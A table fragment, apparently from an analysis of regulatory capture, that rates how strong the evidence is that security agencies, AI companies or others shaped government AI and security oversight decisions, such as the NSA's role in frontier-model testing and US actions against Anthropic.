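| Halt to CAISI's public reports | Security officials | Partial | The halt may have reflected the president's policy and not the agencies' interests |
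| NSA's lead role in judging frontier models | NSA | Weak | Nobody has shown that the NSA distorted a test |
| Renaming of the British and American institutes | Security agencies | Weak | Nobody has compared what they tested before and after |
| Removal of British advice on Apple's encrypted backups | Home Office | Partial | The government has not said who removed it or why |
| Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of the nuclear industry | Nuclear companies | Weak | Congress itself told the commission to promote the industry |
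| AI companies' submissions on the Action Plan | AI companies | Partial | The administration already favoured deregulation |
| Project Meridian | Defence and AI companies | Weak | The panel has yet to change any policy |
| Export-control order against Anthropic | Unclear | Weak | The government has not published its reasons |
| Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic | Pentagon | Weak, though the evidence of coercion is strong | No public body has been shown to have changed its conduct as a result |
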